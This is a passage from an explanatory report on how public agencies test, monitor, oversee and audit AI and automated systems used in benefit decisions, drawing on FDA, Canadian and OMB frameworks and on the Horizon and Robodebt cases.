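Some officials doubt that government can keep doing this kind of review. Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). The department's workforce had fallen 18% by mid-June 2025, from 110,384 to 90,078, according to inspector general's figures (cited in Clayton, 2025, *USDA's Staffing Cuts Detailed*).

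Rojas would give AI agents minimal privileges and let them work unsupervised only if the agency had a good risk management framework and a well-protected network that it monitored continuously. Ajay Phogat, an adviser to the chief information officer at US Customs and Border Protection, supported keeping humans in the loop. He compared deploying AI to giving a child a gun, and said that whoever does so remains responsible for the consequences.

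Rojas and Phogat were talking about AI tools and network security, not decisions on benefits or asylum. Rojas's safeguards suit a software agent whose main danger is gaining access to something it shouldn't. They would not reveal that a system with correct permissions had wrongly refused a claimant. Phogat is right that the agency remains responsible, but it still lacks reviewers.

### When the agency cannot staff the review

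The office with four reviewers has several choices. Suppose the system recommends refusing 300 of the 1,000 claims, and that 60 of the people refused would ask for a review lasting an hour each:

| Choice | Hours a week | Who gets no full review |
|---|---|---|
| Review every case for 20 minutes | 333 | Nobody |
| Review every case in the time available | 120 | Everybody |
| Review only the proposed refusals | 100 | 700 people |
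| Review only the 200 least certain cases | 67 | 800 people |
| Review only on request | 60 | 940 people |

Spreading the reviewers across every case is probably the worst choice, although it lets the office say that a person checked each decision. Seven minutes per case may be too short to find errors, and the law may treat the decisions as automated anyway. Claimants could then also miss out on the safeguards that come with openly automated decisions, because the office would not think it owed them.

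Reviewing only the refusals protects people from losing money they are entitled to, and it leaves 20 of the 120 hours for checking a sample of 60 approvals. Checking approvals matters to claimants as well as taxpayers, since someone who receives too much may later have to repay the excess. Approvals also have legal effects, so the office should not assume it can automate them without legal authority.

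If the office reviews cases only on request, it is running an automated system and has to meet the rules for one. In the EU, it would usually need a law that authorizes this and provides suitable safeguards. The Dutch authority considers that the Netherlands' general provision authorizes public bodies to automate decisions but lacks these safeguards, so an agency has to check, for each process, whether other law supplies them. Relying on requests also misses errors, because many people never challenge a wrong decision, as Michigan's fraud findings showed.

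The office could also hire more reviewers and count their time as part of the system's cost. If the system saves 250 hours of casework a week but proper review takes 333, it creates more work than it saves. For simple conditions, such as an age limit, a published rule may need much less review than a model.

The last option is to stop using the system for some decisions. If four officials spent an hour on each case, they would decide only 120 a week, and the other 880 people would have to wait. The office could hardly do this for every claim, but it could do it for a few dozen severe decisions, such as stopping a family's only income.

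## What must an agency prove before and after it relies on a system?

The more harm a wrong output can do, the more an agency should have to prove before it relies on the system. Few agencies have the resources to test every tool as thoroughly as one that cuts off people's income, and that much testing would be wasted on most tools.

An agency should also decide whether to use AI at all before it plans any tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) says that too many US state leaders skip this question and go straight to how to use it. The written justification that Green proposes would require an agency to answer it.

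### The FDA's seven steps

The FDA guidance on AI in medicines regulation sets out one way to match the proof to the stakes. The FDA published it as a draft in January 2025, and even a final version would not be binding. It has seven steps:

1. Define the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, including what other evidence will count.
3. Rate the risk, based on the model's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision.
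4. Plan how to test the model.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Report the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is good enough for this use.

In step 3, the company rates influence and consequence separately, then combines them. In the earlier examples, the system that checks vials is medium risk, and the model that sends trial participants home is high risk. The consequence rating depends on the decision, so it would be the same if a person made that decision without a model.

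The higher the risk, the more the company has to show in step 4 and the stricter the pass marks should be. The plan should explain where the labels came from, how the test data were kept separate from the training data, and how uncertain each performance figure is. If people will review the outputs, the company should test the people and the model together.

The FDA strongly encourages companies to discuss the risk rating and the plan with it early, which is valuable because a company that sees its results first can choose a pass mark its model already meets. A benefit agency usually has no outside reviewer like the FDA. It sets its own pass mark, runs its own test and judges the result, so it should at least publish the plan before testing or have an outsider approve it. The guidance doesn't set the pass marks, so an agency would have to work them out from the harm each kind of error does.

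### One tool, two uses

Suppose a benefit office receives 10,000 letters a week, and 500 of them report that the claimant has started work. A language model labels each letter by subject. It gives the "started work" label to 480 of those 500 letters and, by mistake, to 95 of the other 9,500, so about 83% of the 575 letters with this label are labelled correctly.

The office could use the label to send letters to the right team, or to stop people's payments:

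| | Sorting post | Stopping a benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which team should open this letter? | Has this person's entitlement ended? |
| Influence | High, because nobody else sorts the letters | High, because nobody checks before the payment stops |
| Consequence of a mistake | Low, because the wrong team passes the letter on | High, because a household loses its income |
| Risk | Medium at most | High |
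| Suitable test | Reread 300 random letters | Check at least 300 proposed stops against the facts |

A clerk could do the test for sorting in a day or two. If six of the 300 letters have the wrong label, the true error rate is probably between 1% and 4%, which most offices could accept. The office should still find out how long misdirected letters take to reach the right team, because a three-week delay could make someone miss an appeal deadline.

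The same tool falls well short of the accuracy needed to stop benefits. Under the costs used earlier, stopping a payment is justified only if the chance of being right is above 90%, and this tool averages 83%. The real figure would be even lower, because someone who starts a part-time job may still be entitled to some benefit.

If the office decides that no more than one stop in 100 may be wrong, then by the rule of three it would need to see about 300 proposed stops without an error. This tool would propose about 50. The testers would also have to call claimants or check payroll records, because rereading the letters would not always show whether someone had started work. For example, a claimant who writes "I start on 1 June if my references are accepted" has not started yet, and her letter can't show whether she later did.

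If a model isn't good enough, the FDA suggests adding other evidence to reduce its influence, testing it more rigorously or giving it more data, adding controls, changing the modelling approach, or rejecting or revising the use. Here the cheapest option is to reduce the tool's influence. The office could write to everyone whose letter has the label, ask for a start date and a payslip, and stop payments only on the basis of the replies. The tool's 95 weekly mistakes would then lead to 95 unnecessary letters.

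### Canada's four levels

Canada rates its systems with a compulsory questionnaire, which departments complete when design begins and again before launch. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about precautions, worth up to 77. The risk score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level:

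| Level | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | 0–25% |
| II | Moderate | 26–50% |
| III | High | 51–75% |
| IV | Very high | 76–100% |

The rules on outside review and human involvement become stricter at higher levels, but testing, monitoring, legal advice and a way to challenge the decision are compulsory at every level. Departments must publish the results, so outsiders can at least see how a department rated its own system.

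The level depends only partly on how a system is used. If the benefit office were Canadian, it would give nearly the same answers about the project, the system, the algorithm and the data whether the tool sorted post or stopped payments. Only its answers about the decision and its impact would change much, and those questions are worth 60 of the 169 points. Switching from sorting post to stopping payments could therefore raise the score by at most 36 percentage points, enough to move a tool from Level I to Level III but not to Level IV.

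Precautions can also lower the level. If a department earns at least 80% of the points for precautions, the system's risk score falls by 15%. A system with 90 risk points scores 53%, which is Level III. With 62 points for precautions, its score falls to 45%, which is Level II, but with 61 points it stays at Level III.

Under another rule, departments choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question, which on a risk question means the least risk. A department that doesn't know how its vendor built a model could therefore end up with a lower level, and less to prove, than one that found out. It would be safer to score an unknown as the worst case until someone has checked.

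### The American minimum practices

The White House budget office, OMB, uses a single dividing line. Its 2025 memorandum to federal agencies calls AI "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. It presumes that this covers AI used to decide eligibility for benefits, detect fraud against government services or set benefit penalties. Agencies must apply seven practices to high-impact AI:

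| Practice | What it could mean for a tool that stops benefits |
|---|---|
| Testing before use | Try it on recent letters whose outcome is known |
| Impact assessment | Compare it with the existing process, and have someone who did not help develop it review the assessment |
| Monitoring | Keep checking a sample of stops |
| Training | Teach staff which letters it misreads |
| Human oversight | Give someone the power to halt a stop |
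| Appeals | Offer a prompt review by a person |
| Feedback | Let claimants and staff report problems |

An official must also sign the impact assessment to accept the risk. If a system doesn't comply, the agency must stop using it.

Unlike the FDA, OMB doesn't ask for stricter tests as the risk rises within the high-impact group. A tool that barely qualifies as high-impact must meet requirements under the same seven headings as one that could leave thousands of families without money. But the memorandum does more than the FDA guidance for the people affected, because it provides for appeals, which drug companies don't have to offer.

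It also has some large gaps. A system can count as high-impact even if a person oversees it, but an agency can argue that the output is only one factor among several and so isn't a "principal basis". Systems that follow only rules written by people don't count as AI, so the definition would have excluded Robodebt's averaging formula. Small, short pilots are also exempt, although the agency should apply the practices where practicable. Amsterdam's pilot shows that a trial can involve nearly 1,600 real applications.

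An agency that can't see a vendor's code or data may test the system by sending it questions, or may give the vendor test cases and collect the results. The second method is risky because the vendor could tune its product to those cases. OMB also tells agencies in the memorandum to make sure vendors don't train on test data. A second set of cases that the vendor never sees would be a stronger protection.

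A waiver lets an agency skip one or more practices for a particular system. The agency's chief AI officer must state in writing that compliance would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must also report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and renew it every year, and the agency must publish a summary.

### What US agencies had done

The deadline for the seven practices was 3 April 2026. FedScoop asked 28 agencies about it for the article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance entries for all 90 of its high-impact systems in use and had moved four others out of use. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that did not comply.

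Other claims of compliance were less well supported. NASA said its one high-impact system had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished. The State Department gave no information about an appeal process for its two remaining high-impact systems. The Departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Transportation, Commerce, and Health and Human Services had not posted updated inventories or replied to FedScoop.

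Some agencies instead reclassified systems as not high-impact. The Department of Energy did this with two systems, including Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it with a records system. These changes may well be right, since a records tool is unlikely to be the basis for a decision about anyone's rights. But reclassification removes the whole burden of proof, so outsiders should examine the reasons for it as closely as they would examine any waiver.

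FedScoop found only one waiver in use, which excused a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review. The Department of Energy had listed the tool as not high-impact, so it shouldn't have needed a waiver. Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, thinks waivers could become more common.

Even a complete inventory entry mostly shows that an agency says it tested the system. A reader also needs the test result to judge the system.

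### When the world changes after the test

A test measures how a system performed on a particular set of cases. *Data drift* means that new inputs come to differ from those the developers used. If the benefit office replaces its paper form with a phone app, claimants may send two-line messages instead of letters, and a model trained on letters may misread them.

The office can look for drift without knowing the correct labels. It can compare each week's letters with the test data, for example by their length, their language and the share that get each label. Suppose the "started work" label normally goes to 6% of letters and one week goes to 10%. Shops may be hiring for Christmas, or the model may be mislabelling the new letters, so someone has to read a sample to find out.

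This comparison can't detect when the right answer changes. If Parliament raises the earnings limit in April, the letters in May will look just like the letters in March, but a model that still applies the old limit will get some of them wrong. The office should also keep checking a random sample of outputs, including cases the system didn't flag.

A vendor's update can change which cases a system gets wrong without changing its overall accuracy. Suppose the office runs 1,000 old letters through both versions of the model, and each labels 980 correctly. The new version may have fixed 15 errors and introduced 15 others. If most of the new errors are in letters written in Polish, the update has created a serious problem that can't be seen in the total. Staff should read every letter that the two versions label differently. To do this before the update goes live, the office needs a contract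 that requires the vendor to give notice of updates and lets the office stay on the old version for a while.

American and Canadian rules broadly agree that a system should be reassessed after a significant change. The FDA wants companies to decide in advance what will trigger a retest, and to repeat the affected steps after a change. Canada's departments must complete a new assessment after a significant modification, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. OMB counts a significant change in an agency's purpose for using the AI as such a modification. So if the office starts using its post sorter to stop benefits, it has to assess the system again, even if the code hasn't changed.

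### Logs and a rule for stopping

When a claimant complains in November that her payment stopped in March, the office needs to reconstruct what happened. The log should contain the letter as the system received it, the model's version and instructions, the output, any threshold in force, and what the official opened and changed. The office must save the output because running the letter through the system again may not reproduce it.

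A good log also helps people who never complained. If one version of the model was at fault, the office can find every other letter that version handled. The log contains a lot of personal data, so the office can't keep it forever, but it should keep it at least until the deadlines for appeals and for recovering overpayments have passed.

An agency should also decide in advance what would make it switch the system off. Amsterdam's officials began to disagree about whether to continue only after they had seen the bad results. By then, people have spent money and made promises, so continuing for another 12 months can seem reasonable.

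Suppose staff check the post sorter by rereading 200 random letters each week and normally find four errors. The number will vary by chance, so the office shouldn't react to six. If it returns to sorting by hand whenever staff find ten or more, it can expect a false alarm about once every two and a half years. If the true error rate rises from 2% to 6%, staff will find at least ten errors in about three weeks out of four.

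Statistical checks are much slower to detect a rise in rare errors. Suppose 1% of a better tool's decisions to stop benefits are wrong, and staff check 100 of these decisions a month. An alarm set at four or more errors a month would go off by chance in about 2% of months. If the error rate tripled to 3%, the alarm would still go off in only about a third of months, so the office might go on wrongly stopping payments for some time.

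Some events should therefore stop a high-risk system without any counting, such as an unannounced update, a logging failure or a change in the law that the system doesn't yet reflect. The rule should name the person who can switch the system off. The agency must also be able to manage without the system, so some staff must still know how to do the work.

### Why few appeals prove little

Agencies sometimes point to a low number of appeals as a sign that their decisions are accurate. Suppose an office refuses 10,000 claims and 1,000 of the refusals are wrong. One in ten of the people it wrongly refused appeals, as does one in 50 of the others, and the tribunal decides every appeal correctly:

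| | Number |
|---|---|
| Refusals | 10,000 |
| Wrong refusals | 1,000 |
| Appeals | 280 |
| Successful appeals | 100 |

The office could say that the tribunal overturned only 1% of its refusals, while a critic could say that 36% of appeals succeeded. Neither figure measures the true error rate, which is 10%. If the office made the appeal form twice as long and half as many people appealed, it could claim that the tribunal overturned only 0.5% of its refusals.

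Many wrong decisions can go unappealed. Michigan reviewed about 62,800 unemployment fraud penalties that people had not appealed, and it reversed about 44,000 of them.

Appeals also reveal only some kinds of error. Someone who wrongly receives a benefit has no reason to appeal, and people whom a model selects for investigation may have no decision to appeal. A case that the agency concedes before the hearing may never appear in the tribunal's figures.

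Appeals are much better at identifying faults than at measuring how common they are. A claimant often has facts that the system lacked, as Ines did with her January timesheet. If the agency treats her case as a one-off, it corrects one refusal, but searching for other payslips with an "adjustment" might reveal 60 more people with the same problem. An agency should record the cause of every successful appeal and look for other cases like it. To estimate the error rate, it should have someone reassess a random sample of refusals, including those that nobody appealed.

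### Horizon and the burden of proof

An appeal is also of little use if the person has to prove that a computer went wrong and only the other side can examine it. Subpostmasters, who run local post offices in Britain, faced this problem for years when the Post Office's accounting software, Horizon, showed money missing from their branches. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on the basis of Horizon evidence, and the software turned out to be faulty. In 2024 an Act of Parliament quashed Horizon convictions. Horizon was ordinary software, but the same problem arises with AI.

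Under section 69 of a 1984 Act, anyone relying on computer evidence in an English criminal case had to show that nobody had used the computer improperly, and that it had either worked properly or had faults that did not affect its output, as Baroness Chakrabarti explained in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section in 1997, and the repeal took effect in 2000. According to Law Gazette, the Post Office had wanted this change.

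Courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) summarises this as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show otherwise.

Suppose Horizon shows £4,000 missing from a branch, and the subpostmaster knows she didn't take it. To prove a software fault, she needs the transaction records, the list of known bugs and an expert who can read both. The Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, can produce these far more easily than she can. Missing evidence counts against whichever side has the burden of proof, whether she has to prove the fault or the Post Office has to prove that the software worked.

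It is harder to say how much the presumption contributed. *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, a post on the Post Office Scandal site, states that nobody is known to have quoted the presumption in any subpostmaster's case. But a presumption can matter even if nobody mentions it, because it determines which side has to find evidence.

Mayer Brown counts 90 convictions of subpostmasters in the 11 years before 1999, or about eight a year, compared with more than 50 a year afterwards. The Post Office may have become keener to prosecute, but a rise that large should have been enough to make someone ask whether subpostmasters had really become so much less honest.

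### Reform in 2026

The presumption still appears to be in force in December 2026. The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on it in January 2025. In February 2026 Chakrabarti proposed bringing back section 69, and in March she proposed a milder replacement, but she withdrew both amendments. According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Arbuthnot, who has campaigned for the subpostmasters, had the impression that the minister would deal with the problem through court rules. He pointed out that this leaves the presumption itself in place. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026) changed those rules from October but did not amend the parts on expert evidence or hearsay.

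Successive governments have resisted change because almost every criminal case involves some computer evidence, and proving that each device worked could cause long delays. Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26* quotes ministers from two governments making this argument in nearly the same words. Arbuthnot replied that France, Germany and India are all stricter about computer evidence, and that their criminal courts still function.

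The objection has some force against section 69. In a comment below the Post Office Scandal post, a reader who is apparently an experienced expert witness recalls a case in which a store detective certified that a computer was working. A certificate like that wastes time and proves nothing. The objection is much weaker against Chakrabarti's March proposal, which would have required proof of reliability only if someone challenged the evidence on reasonable grounds, so nobody would have had to prove that a car park's clock was right unless the time was in dispute.

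The problem extends beyond Horizon. Lord Beamish told the same debate in March that some subpostmasters were convicted on evidence from an earlier program called Capture, and that the Post Office was opposing the first of their cases to reach the Court of Appeal (Parallel Parliament). *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (Flinders, 2026) reports that in June an influential group told the Post Office there was a "clear case" that the Capture convictions were unsafe. The Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* describes a bug in the court service's own systems that caused evidence to be lost, overwritten or hidden.

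The presumption is a rule for criminal courts, but a benefit office can create the same imbalance by telling a claimant "our records show that you owe £900". The office holds the records and logs, so it should have to show that they are right once the claimant gives a reason to doubt them. An earlier proposal by Arbuthnot and others, reproduced in the Post Office Scandal post, lists things a court could consider, such as how the operator fixes errors, who can alter the data and how often an independent body audits the system. An agency with good logs and test results could answer most of these questions in a day.

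### What public auditors found

Public audit offices can demand documents that claimants and journalists rarely see. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms that public bodies were using, and only three met all its basic requirements. The police had not checked their crime prediction system for bias. The office responsible for identity documents could not independently verify whether its algorithm correctly judged the quality of passport photos.

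In 2024 the Court of Audit looked at AI across central government. Seventy organizations reported 433 systems, only about 5% of which were in the public algorithm register. The organizations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems in use.

These audits mostly examined whether the organizations had their systems under control, so a system that passed could still make many mistakes. The 2024 figures also relied on what the organizations reported, so they left out any system an organization didn't know it had. If an agency has never tested a vendor's product, it will have no test results to give an auditor. The problem was more serious in Australia, where an official intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation of Robodebt.

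Auditors can reduce this dependence by drawing their own random sample of decisions and having independent experts decide those cases again. This requires the case files, but not the vendor's code or the agency's own assessment of the system.
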